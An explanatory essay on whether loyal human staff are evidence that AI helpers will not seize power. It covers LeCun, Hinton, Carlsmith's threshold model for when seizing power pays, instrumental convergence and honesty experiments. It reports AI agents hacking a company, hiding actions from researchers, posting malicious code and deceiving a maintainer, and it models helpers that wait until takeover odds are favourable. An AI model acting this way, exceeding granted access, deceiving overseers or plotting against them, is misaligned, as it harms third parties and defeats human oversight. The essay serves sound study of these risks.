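# Human assistants, employees and professionals as evidence about whether AI helpers will seek power

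## The argument from loyal human staff

Secretaries, lawyers, civil servants and managers often know more and reason better than the people they work for, and few of them try to take their employers' place. Some researchers find this reassuring about artificial intelligence (AI), because if able people can spend whole careers serving less able ones, very capable AI systems may do the same. The argument bears on whether people could keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, a central question of AI safety. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, and one of its best-known opponents is Geoffrey Hinton. The two computer scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind present-day AI.

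### LeCun's staff analogy

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument in a Twitter post in August 2023. He wrote that the cleverest people do not dominate human societies and are not the ones who most want to. He argued that evolution built the wish to dominate into social species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans are "pretty darn smart", he wrote, but lack this wish because they are not a social species. He added that the staff of a politician or business leader are often smarter than the leader, yet the leader makes the decisions and most of the staff "have no desire to take their place". He expected AI to be the same because people would build it that way: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun also argued that AI would not have survival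 or reproduction as its primary goal and would not compete with people for the same resources, since people would dictate its goals.

The orangutan is clever but lacks the drive to dominate, so it is some evidence that an animal can have intelligence without that drive. The staff member is a different kind of evidence, because humans, on LeCun's own account, do have the drive. He explains that it varies from person to person, and presumably many assistants are people in whom it is weak. This explains staff behaviour by temperament, which is one of several possible explanations.

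LeCun has kept using the comparison. In another post, reported by Harrison Dupré in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he observed that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves and wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Some readers thought this echoed an old defence of slavery, and LeCun replied that he believed in no natural hierarchy among people. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones, that "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, 2025, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*).

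The fullest recent version of the argument is in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*. LeCun says that AI will work as "a staff of diligent research assistants", and that people will still tell it what to work on even where it is better at research than they are. He also compares the relationship to that between a doctoral adviser and a student, but immediately adds that the student is meant to become autonomous eventually. That difference makes the comparison awkward for his purposes, because an adviser has authority over a student for only a few years and both expect it to end. Later, LeCun describes how he tried to run a research laboratory by hiring the best people, pointing them in a good direction and not interfering. A manager who does this relies far more on the character of the staff than on supervision.

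### Helpers, principals and three kinds of ambition

A helper is a person or AI system that acts on behalf of someone else, such as a secretary who answers an executive's letters. The principal is the person or organization the helper acts for, such as the client whose house sale a solicitor handles.

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep control over resources, people or decisions beyond what the task and the principal allow. A bookkeeper who makes sure nobody else learns the password to the accounts is seeking power, even if every entry in the books is correct. A seizure of power is the extreme case, in which a helper takes away the principal's ability to decide or to remove the helper. For example, the manager of a family firm might trick the ageing owner into signing over the voting shares, so that the owner can no longer dismiss the manager.

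Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power is useful for many different final goals, so agents with very different goals may seek it. For example, a plumber, a dog-walker and a decorator want different things from the same house, but each would find a key useful, whether or not they enjoy having keys for their own sake.

In a workplace, "seeking power" can mean at least three things, and how strong the argument from loyal staff looks depends on which is meant. The most visible is open ambition for promotion. A deputy who applies for the director's job when it falls vacant is not seeking power in the sense just defined, because the principal allows it. The second is quiet enrichment, such as padding expenses, steering a contract to a cousin, or spreading a week's work over two. A helper who does this takes more than the principal would agree to, but has good reason to leave in place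 the principal who pays them. The third is seizing power, which means taking control from the principal.

LeCun's phrase about having "no desire to take their place" conflates wanting a superior's job with seizing it. Plenty of staff would like the boss's job, and many politicians began as somebody's aide, but staff rarely take the job without the consent of the boss, the board or the voters. The argument therefore rests on how staff behave, which is weaker evidence of what they want than LeCun suggests. An ambitious deputy who is waiting for a vacancy may behave for ten years exactly like a deputy with no ambition. Self-enrichment is also common enough that large organisations employ auditors to look for it, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of human helpers as simply loyal. The evidence supports the narrower claim that human helpers rarely take control from their principals.

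### Hinton's assistants and mothers

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave the best-known answer to this argument at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He was challenging the technology industry's general assumption that people must and can stay in control of AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025). "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully."

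In LeCun's account, a human assistant stays in place because he or she has no wish to rule. Hinton's remark implies a rival explanation, that the assistant stays in place at least partly because the employer can end the arrangement. Hinton doubts that people could do so with a system much smarter than they are. He asked the audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds while also working for them. An adult in that position would have little trouble getting round them.

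Hinton also gave a reason why an AI system would try to gain control. He said at the same conference that any smart agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to MIT Sloan, he had earlier told an audience that more control is a good subgoal "because it helps you achieve other goals". This argument, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on rejecting LeCun's point about baboons and orangutans. LeCun may well be right that intelligence does not bring a desire for rank, but an agent without that desire could still seek control because it is useful, as a plumber wants keys in order to do a job.

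Hinton offers the mother in place of the assistant, calling her "the only model we have" of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. "Only" is too strong if any difference in intelligence counts, because staff who are cleverer than their boss, LeCun's example, would be a second and very common model. The claim is plausible if Hinton means a large difference, as there is in all his comparisons. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026 Hinton likened human supervision of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The two men are to some extent generalising from different cases, LeCun from advisers somewhat abler than their leader and Hinton from adults with young children.

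LeCun replied to the Las Vegas speech the same month. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes him calling the proposal a simplified version of his own approach, "objective-driven AI", in which the system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. The guardrails he listed include subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts.

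Both men therefore put their hopes in motives that developers build in, but they disagree about who would be in charge. LeCun's system submits to humans, while Hinton's does not. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother", Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He added that technology leaders would resist the idea because they assume humans must stay in control. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but it cannot replace her or overrule her about much. Judged by the definition of a seizure of power, Hinton's proposal largely gives up on preventing one and tries to make the result kind, so it does not defend the claim that AI helpers will remain helpers. Boran (2026) objected for a different reason, arguing that people need governance and accountability from AI, not "a dated view of motherhood".

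Neither man has shown how to produce the motives he wants. Hinton said he did not know how to do it technically, according to *Entrepreneur*. LeCun's guardrails require a system that plans its actions towards a stated objective, and in the *Dædalus* interview he says that pure large language models, which underlie today's chatbots, cannot really do this. He also says that training such models on expert answers always leaves a long tail of prompts uncovered. He was talking about competence, but such gaps would matter at least as much for conduct.

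### What each has said since

Hinton has kept to his position. In Toronto in spring 2026, he urged developers to abandon the executive assistant as a model for AI, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In September he described an AI system told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method, while a really smart one would see that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. Hinton grants that intelligence can make a helper safer by helping it grasp what the principal meant. He still expects even a benevolent superintelligence to take control much of the time, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In most offices, an efficient assistant has done a mild form of this, taking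 over the boss's diary, then the correspondence, and eventually some of the decisions, to save the boss trouble.

According to Field, Hinton said in November that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". LeCun also separates intelligence from goals, but he infers that a highly intelligent system need not want to dominate, while Hinton infers that it need not want to serve. Both inferences are correct, and they leave open what any particular system will want.

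LeCun and Hinton disagreed about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them. Hinton stressed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had hidden what they did from the researchers. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems to complete its assignment is both following instructions and gaining access that nobody gave it. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior even in a system with no interest in dominating anyone.

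Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in November, described a similar case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Field reports that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, created a second agent that posed as a user to win over the human maintainer, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is power-seeking on a small scale, far short of a seizure of power, but LeCun's ideal staff member would not behave this way.

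By then LeCun's defence had shifted from the temperament of the staff member he described in 2023 to the surroundings of an agent that is safe only inside a well-built sandbox. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he gave another reason, that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and progress will be too gradual for a system that could do so to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). These reasons are consistent, but a system could satisfy one and fail another.

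### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human helpers, including those abler than their principals, rarely seize power.
2. They refrain because of certain features, X, of themselves or their surroundings.
3. AI helpers will have X.
4. Therefore AI helpers will refrain.

In his remark about firing assistants, Hinton largely assumes premise 1 and offers an explanation for it. The dispute is about what X is, and therefore whether premise 3 is true. Without knowing what X is, we can infer nothing about AI from the human record. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose staff have never robbed the till can infer little about the next employee without knowing whether the staff were honest or were deterred by the camera above the counter. If the camera deterred them, their good record is evidence only about how employees behave when there is a camera.

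A restraint is any feature of a helper or its surroundings that makes seizing power less attractive or less feasible. The seven main candidates are the helper's character, pay combined with monitoring, limited ability, the need for accomplices (other people or systems whose cooperation the helper would require), the inability to copy oneself, the law, and the prospect of dismissal. Some affect what the helper wants, and others affect what it could get away with. How they combine depends on what the helper would gain by seizing power and how likely it would be to succeed.

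What premise 3 claims depends on which restraint X stands for. If X is the need for accomplices, the premise is about the conditions AI systems will work in. If X is character, it is about alignment training, which is meant to give an AI model the aims and conduct its developers intend. In that case, LeCun's "we will design" is a promise that this training, or a better successor, will succeed. Hinton doubts that current methods, which partly train models on people's ratings of their answers, will do so. He said in November that a system that produces answers people like may still not be pursuing the goals they intended.

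X may also be several restraints at once. If any one of them is enough to hold a helper back, an AI system could lack most of them and still be safe. If they work only in combination, losing one could make the rest ineffective. We can't tell which is true from ordinary employees, because they are subject to all seven restraints: they were decently brought up, earn a salary, have roughly human ability, would need help, have one body, can be taken to court, and can lose their jobs. The informative cases are those where a restraint is weak or missing, such as a palace guard whom the ruler dares not dismiss, or a lawyer with sole control over a confused client's money.

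If premise 3 is false, the good conduct of secretaries and civil servants is no evidence that AI helpers will not seize power, but it does not follow that they will.

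## When taking power would pay a helper

Whether a helper without these restraints would try to seize power depends partly on whether it would gain by trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) set out a way to assess this in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He wrote mainly about AI systems taking over the world, but his framework also covers milder power-seeking, such as resisting shutdown. In a later essay, he applied the framework to an employee thinking of stealing from her company.

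### Preconditions

Whether a helper would gain from taking power matters only if the helper can search for plans, choose between them and carry one out, and if its behaviour in the case at hand comes from such planning. A language model may be able to write a good plan without its output being the result of one. The helper must also stick to its plan, which people who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail to do.

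A helper will try to take power only if it considers a plan for doing so. Someone who goes to fetch coffee does not think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this person with a sociopath who feels no guilt and has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, although he would profit from it. The two look alike from the outside, but the sociopath would rob his neighbour once the idea occurred to him.

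The helper must also care at least a little about some outcome in the world, because power is useful for bringing outcomes about. That outcome must be far enough in the future for the helper to have time to gain power and use it. An AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with more computing power, but it may not have time to steal any.

Human helpers meet all these conditions. Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet them too, or come close, because developers want systems that can run a company or a week-long project. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many useful tasks are short, though some, such as managing a pension, are long. So if a capable AI agent and a capable secretary differ in their readiness to seize power, the cause is more likely to be their incentives than these conditions.

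### The threshold probability

Carlsmith compares the helper's best plan for taking power with its "best benign alternative", the best it can do without taking power. The choice depends on five factors: how much the helper values that alternative, how much it values success, how much it dislikes failure, its inhibitions about the means, and its chance of success. He assumes the helper weighs these roughly by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. He does not write out a formula, but a simple one follows.

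Let H be the worth to the helper of continued service, S the worth of a successful seizure, F the worth of a failed one, and c the moral or other cost of trying, which the helper bears whether it wins or loses. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F − c. That is more than H when

p > (H − F + c) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the chance of success above which seizing power is worth more to the helper than continuing to serve.

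For the manager who might trick the ageing owner of a family firm into signing over the voting shares, suppose that H = 10, S = 1000, F = −100 and c = 20. The threshold is then 130/1100, or about 12%, so a manager with a one-in-ten chance of success stays loyal and one with a one-in-seven chance makes the attempt. If the manager would lose only the job by failing and has no scruples, then F = 0 and c = 0, and the threshold drops to 10/1000, or 1%. Most of the difference comes from the fear of failure, which alone would put the threshold at 10%, while scruples alone would put it at 3%.

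These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for any helper. The result also depends heavily on them. If success were worth 10,000, the 12% would fall to about 1.3%, and if service were worth 100, it would rise to 20%.

Carlsmith supposes that his employee has an even chance of hacking the payment system and getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. On the family firm's numbers she should go ahead, yet most employees presumably would not. Their scruples may be much stronger, but c would have to be 440 to raise the threshold to 50% with the other numbers unchanged. Or $10 million may be worth far less to someone who has to give up her home and friends to keep it. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI takeover. Many people would like to be handed a flourishing kingdom, but fewer would want it if they had to bomb it flat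 to get it. So S has to be the value of the power actually on offer.

### What the restraints change

Some of the seven restraints change the threshold, and others change the helper's chance of reaching it.

| Restraint | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Character | Raises c through inhibitions; can also lower S or raise H |
| Pay and monitoring | Pay raises H; monitoring lowers the chance of success |
| Limited ability | Lowers the chance of success |
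| Need for accomplices | Lowers the chance of success; lowers S if accomplices want a share |
| Inability to copy oneself | Lowers the chance of success |
| Law | Lowers F through punishment |
| Dismissal | Lowers F; lowers the chance of success if the principal can act in time |

If success is worth more than service after subtracting c, harsher punishment for failure pushes the threshold towards 100% but never past it. A helper that is certain to succeed can therefore ignore F. It will hold back only if S − c is less than H, which means that its scruples about the means are strong enough, it likes its present position enough or it wants the power little enough. In the family firm, c would have to exceed 990.

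According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover relies on an extreme case, in which an AI system is so capable that it could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly affects the system's choice. Inhibitions matter less too, because a system that will not lie or kill can look for a route that doesn't count as lying or killing by its own definitions. The system then needs only to see some advantage in having taken over. Carlsmith finds this situation "extremely scary" if it arises, but notes how much the argument depends on it. An AI system with the single aim of making one paperclip might take over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists, if doing so had no downside. Taking over would be much less attractive if the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the system down and destroy the paperclip.

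Carlsmith distinguishes shaping an agent's motives from shaping its options, and observes that societies ordinarily do both. They teach children that stealing is wrong and also make theft difficult. Employers hire accountants without requiring that they be trustworthy with unlimited power.

### Contented or deterred

A contented helper would go on serving even with an excellent chance of seizing power, while a deterred helper serves only because its chance is below the threshold. If the threshold is 12%, a secretary with one chance in a thousand of taking over the firm will keep answering letters whether contented or deterred.

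Suppose an observer begins by thinking the two kinds equally likely. A contented secretary will certainly finish a career without an attempt. A deterred one will do so with probability 0.999, if we allow for the rare person who badly misjudges the odds. After a blameless career, the probability that the secretary is contented is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5003.

After forty years of good service, the observer's probability that the helper is contented has risen from 50% to 50.03%. Suppose that a helper then has an opportunity with a chance of success well above the threshold, and that a deterred helper would take such an opportunity four times in five. If this helper doesn't take it, the probability that it is contented rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%.

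There have been millions of secretaries, but the size of that record matters less than whether it includes helpers who could have won. If all secretaries were of one kind, and we guess that one deterred secretary in a thousand misjudges the odds, about 1,600 blameless careers would be as much evidence as one declined opportunity. If only one in a million does, the same evidence takes about 1.6 million careers. Secretaries are also not all of one kind, and even a largely contented profession will include a few people who try to take power, so a record with no attempts is hard to find.

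Petty misconduct is more informative in one respect, because its chance of success is often high. If an assistant could pad expenses unnoticed but never does, that is some evidence that the assistant is content with honest pay. It is weaker evidence about what the assistant would do with a chance to take the whole company, where S is far larger.

The same calculation applies to an AI system that behaves well while it is too weak to do anything else. It also suggests that a deterred helper's behavior may not worsen gradually as the helper becomes more capable. If the threshold is 12%, a helper whose chance of success rises from 1% to 11% gives no sign that its attitude to seizing power is changing, but at 13% it tries to seize power.

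### Whether most goals favour power

The formula takes the worth of success as given. Instrumental convergence is partly a claim about that worth: power would be useful to agents with very different goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests how much this claim predicts. Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are completely unknown, and represents this ignorance by drawing its preferences at random, with every outcome equally likely to be its favourite. The agent always chooses the option that gives it the highest expected value.

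He measures power by the range of prospects the agent can bring about, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He proves that if one position offers every prospect another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the better position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money or computing power may come close to widening the range in every direction.

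Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for these the prediction often fails. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at one in twelve each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the veto, because it guarantees a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, because a 25% chance is better than one in nine. Neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones random agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about how the agents got their goals.

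The prediction is firmer for agents close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent of this kind wants, no position can be better for it than absolute power, and a position close to that is nearly as attractive. Such an agent may accept large sacrifices or risks to get there if it has little influence now. But Tarsney observes that in a world like the present one, absolute power is out of reach even for the most powerful people, and trying to gain more power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little use in predicting what agents will do.

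Human helpers are in that situation. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because the thesis gives no firm reason to expect a secretary to try to take over the firm. It would be more useful to know how an agent behaves when it has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing, which is the case the threshold describes. Tarsney leaves that question open because the answer depends on how likely the agent is to have each possible set of goals. He also sets aside agents that are averse to power-seeking itself, though he doubts that they would change the general tendency when we know nothing about an agent's preferences.

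The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk are too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would help it. An agent may not pursue power even if power would improve its chances of achieving its goals. The claim that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, if they succeeded, is much stronger still. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the formula, his chance of success is 100%, but c is still large enough to stop him.

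He then examines the best-known attempt to prove the point mathematically, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. If one move leads to more options than another, and any given set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, the move with more options is best in at least as many shuffles as the other move. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so in this sense "most" rewards favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

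Thorstad objects that showing an agent would keep its options open doesn't show that it would disempower people, since it might want those options in order to save the whales. He also shows that the theorem can easily be made to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. Dreamland now has the most options, so according to the theorem agents would tend to go there. If real agents would do so, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if real agents would see little difference between the ways of counting sheep, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

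His last, more fundamental objection is that the shuffles describe agents with other values, while an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling his values could reverse that preference, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it would not make him any more dangerous to old ladies. Carlsmith repeats a similar remark by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, yet factories build working cars.

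This objection is sound, and it also limits the use of Tarsney's random agents. Tarsney accepts this and does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. The question is then how reliably training produces the intended values, which counting possible goals cannot settle. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what a reasonable person would want, but it is poor evidence of what a system would do with power. A chatbot has no means of giving anyone a tumour, and we would expect a contented system and a deterred one to give much the same reply.

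### Barnett's objection

Helpers are not the only people who leave others' power alone. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks that the usual peacefulness of human life is evidence against the argument for AI takeover. He raised the objection in an April 2024 comment on a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. If agents that do not share our goals will naturally try to take over, he argued, then people and countries with different goals should constantly be trying to take over from one another. Mostly they are not, so he concluded that the argument "proves too much".

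Barnett's own explanation is that conquest is seldom worthwhile. In a second comment, beneath Carlsmith's essay, he pointed out that war is wasteful and may fail, and that other AI systems would have reasons to fight back alongside people. An AI system could instead act lawfully, by campaigning for the right to own its labour, selling its services and buying all the paperclips it wants. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this fits Carlsmith's scheme as a claim about the best benign alternative. If lawful prosperity were worth 900 to the family firm's manager instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 12% to about 93%.

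The obvious reply to the objection is that most people lack the power to win. This seems right for an individual helper, and it explains why the secretary's good behaviour is such weak evidence. Barnett anticipated the reply, however. He wrote that one can easily pick out a set of people who together control more than 99% of the world's wealth and who could take the rest if they united. They do not, largely because they are not coordinated, and AI systems might not be coordinated either. He also mentioned that his values do not fully match almost anyone else's and that the rest of the world, which could certainly disempower him violently, has not done so.

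So the reply needs amending, because those who could win often have little to gain, just as the world would gain little from disempowering Barnett, or they cannot act together. Dung answered similarly in the same discussion, saying that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for other people's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control, but that the result is hard to predict if the agent is not unified or has some concern for others. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Barnett doubts that AI systems will form a single coalition against people.

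They also disagree about how much of the present peace is due to people's regard for one another. Barnett attributes it to the costs of war, and says most social scientists do too. Wei Dai replied that economists have not settled why wars happen, although their simplest model predicts that rational parties will negotiate. Negotiation may fail, for instance, if the parties disagree about who would win. If the AI side puts its chance of victory at 99% and the human side puts its own at 50%, each may hold out for a matching share, and those shares add up to 149% of what there is to divide. Dai thought that empathy must also contribute to the peace. Later in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. That shows that empathy is not enough for peace, but it may still contribute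 to it.

Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett's second comment with a less reassuring precedent, the extinction of the Neanderthals. He argued that they died out largely because of what early modern humans did, even though violence had serious drawbacks for those humans too and no single human was in charge of the rest. Barnett agreed that such things can happen but denied that they happen by default.

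Barnett's objection succeeds against anyone who infers a takeover attempt from a difference in goals alone. It does not show that an attempt would never be worthwhile, because the losses he expects from a war depend on the balance of strength, and a side that is sure to win quickly would lose much less. He is also concerned with violent or unlawful takeover, and says it would not trouble him much if AI systems lawfully came to own almost everything. A principal who wants to remain able to dismiss a helper may disagree.

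Barnett's argument that an AI would do better by prospering lawfully than by conquest also requires the lawful option to be available. A human secretary can resign, start a business and keep the profits, but an AI helper today owns neither its labour nor its earnings. People would have to change the law before it could prosper this way.

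## Character, upbringing and selection

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, and LeCun's ideal staff member does not want to run the office. Both men attribute good conduct to a person's character. In the threshold formula, this kind of character mainly raises c, the cost of trying. Whether an AI helper could have such a character depends partly on how people acquire theirs.

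### The wish for approval

In *Social status part 2/2*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, traces the wish to lead to several of them, including one that he loosely describes as a drive to feel feared. All of them are much stronger in some people than in others. He guesses that people have no innate aversion to leading as such, though leading can have consequences that some people strongly dislike. If he is right, a secretary who doesn't want the boss's job may dislike only the speeches and quarrels that come with it, and might happily make the decisions if someone else gave the speeches.

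In late 2025, Byrnes asked the wider question of why people do not usually behave like ruthless planners who treat one another as tools. He attributes this to a drive he calls Approval Reward. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it reward. Byrnes thinks the brain also has a built-in reward function, which makes pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. Approval Reward is the part of that function that makes other people's reactions to us feel good or bad.

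The drive acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. A secretary who hands over a draft speech feels good if the minister looks delighted and bad if the minister winces. The effect is greatest with people the secretary likes or admires. It also spreads to similar situations, including imaginary ones, so the secretary can get a fainter version of the same pleasure at any moment by picturing the minister's delight. Byrnes suspects that most people do this thousands of times a day, largely without noticing.

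Pride comes from the same source. People tend to picture themselves as others see them, so the thought "I am someone who keeps secrets" is pleasant if the people they admire would approve. Desires that would win this approval come to feel like one's own, while others feel like mere urges. A secretary alone with an unlocked safe can therefore be proud of leaving it shut. People also criticise rule-breakers partly because those they want to impress will then associate the critic with the rule.

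Byrnes does not expect ordinary rewards to have this effect on a machine. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following them, which would leave it free to break them in private. Unlike the button, which responds to behaviour the engineer can see, Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts, so even considering breaking a rule can feel bad.

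This would also discourage long plots. Byrnes argues that people rarely work towards a distant goal for the eventual payoff alone. Someone saving for a car takes pride in the plan from the start and tells friends about it. An employee who plots against an employer for years would miss most of this encouragement, unless the employee has friends who would admire the plot.

That exception matters because Approval Reward does not determine which norms people follow. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Professional training presumably works similarly, with a trainee solicitor learning what to be ashamed of more from the partners she admires than from the rule book. In a regiment that admires officers who overthrow governments, the same drive would encourage a coup.

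Other researchers describe the result without committing to Byrnes's mechanism. According to *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, people have psychological mechanisms for learning the rules around them, following them and punishing anyone who breaks them. These mechanisms seem to be largely fast and automatic, which may help explain why many employees never consider seizing power.

### Where the drive is weak

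Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward has some influence on people even when they are sure nobody will find out what they did. He compares this to the anxiety of someone sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider. But the influence may be small, and people can escape it by avoiding whoever disapproves of them, coming to see that person as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuading themselves that the person would approve after all. A manager who has come to despise the ageing owner of a family firm has lost much of this restraint, even though the manager's upbringing has not changed.

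In some people the drive seems to be weak or missing. Byrnes suggests that this is true of many sociopaths, because their bodies react less strongly to other people, and he puts sociopaths and similar people at roughly 1% of the population. They may still seek dominance, which he attributes to a different drive, or pursue prestige as a means to something else. He describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who went on to head research at a major American university and hold powerful government appointments. Byrnes concludes that institutions alone do not stop such people. The boss's career is also what we would expect of an unscrupulous person who can do better by seeking promotion than by rebelling.

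Byrnes's readers raised several objections. One reader complained that an idea that covers saving for a car can be stretched to cover almost anything, and could not see what it predicts that rival theories do not. This criticism is fair. The theory's biology is also speculative, since Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells it relies on.

Another reader doubted that a wish for approval could explain why people began to punish rule-breakers, because punishing a liar wins the approval of honest people only if they already see punishment as a sign of honesty. Byrnes accepted the point and added an earlier step, in which people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, whether or not a norm is involved, and onlookers learn that anger at an act is a sign of disliking it. Getting angry with liars then becomes a way to impress an honest friend.

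A third objection was that the desire for approval restrains only those who value the approver. People do not seriously guide their conduct by animals' preferences about food or territory, and they can be callous towards distant strangers. An AI system might have the same drive for approval as humans and still give no weight to the opinion of the people it worked for.

The most radical objection was that people's restraint needs no explanation because they do seek power ruthlessly. On this view, they seem restrained only to observers with a naive idea of what effective power-seeking looks like. Observing ordinary office life cannot settle this, so it is more useful to see what people do when they would gain by cheating and nobody can catch them.

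### Who wants to work for the government

The economists Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, ran this kind of test on students who were considering government careers. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. They paid half a rupee per point, so a student could earn between 21 and 126 rupees depending on what they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied. Honest totals should centre on 147, but the median reported total was 164, and 34% of the students reported totals that an honest player would reach only about one time in a hundred.

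The students who cheated more were also more likely to want government jobs. Those with totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want one than those below it, though the statistical evidence for this comparison is fairly weak. The evidence is stronger when Hanna and Wang use the whole range of totals. An increase of one standard deviation in a student's total was associated with a 4.2 percentage point increase in the likelihood of wanting a government job.

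Hanna and Wang tested whether people who lie about dice also cheat at work by giving the task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets. They compared the results with attendance records from surprise visits over about two years. Nurses with dice totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work. A nurse's total did not predict the attendance of the doctor at the same health centre, so the result is unlikely to reflect only a badly run clinic. The nurses' answers to questions about bribery and promotion did not predict their absences, which suggests that an employer may learn little about a helper's honesty by asking.

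The nurses with longer government service tended to report higher totals, which does not support the hope that a career in public service makes people more honest. Those who had stayed longer at the same health centre reported lower totals. Hanna and Wang suggest that corrupt staff may be better at getting themselves moved to good postings, or that health centres may be more likely to keep honest staff. If either explanation is right, the lower totals reflect which nurses stay and tell us little about how the work changes people.

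In Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries, the relationship is reversed. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on screen and then reported the guess. A correct guess earned two kroner, about 33 US cents. An honest student has a 12% chance of ten or more correct guesses, but 73% of the students reported at least ten.

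Because an honest guess is right one time in six, the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated. If a student lies in a fraction θ of the rounds and always claims a win when lying, the expected share of wins is 1/6 + (5/6)θ. For a student who reports Y wins, the estimate is therefore

θ = (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6).

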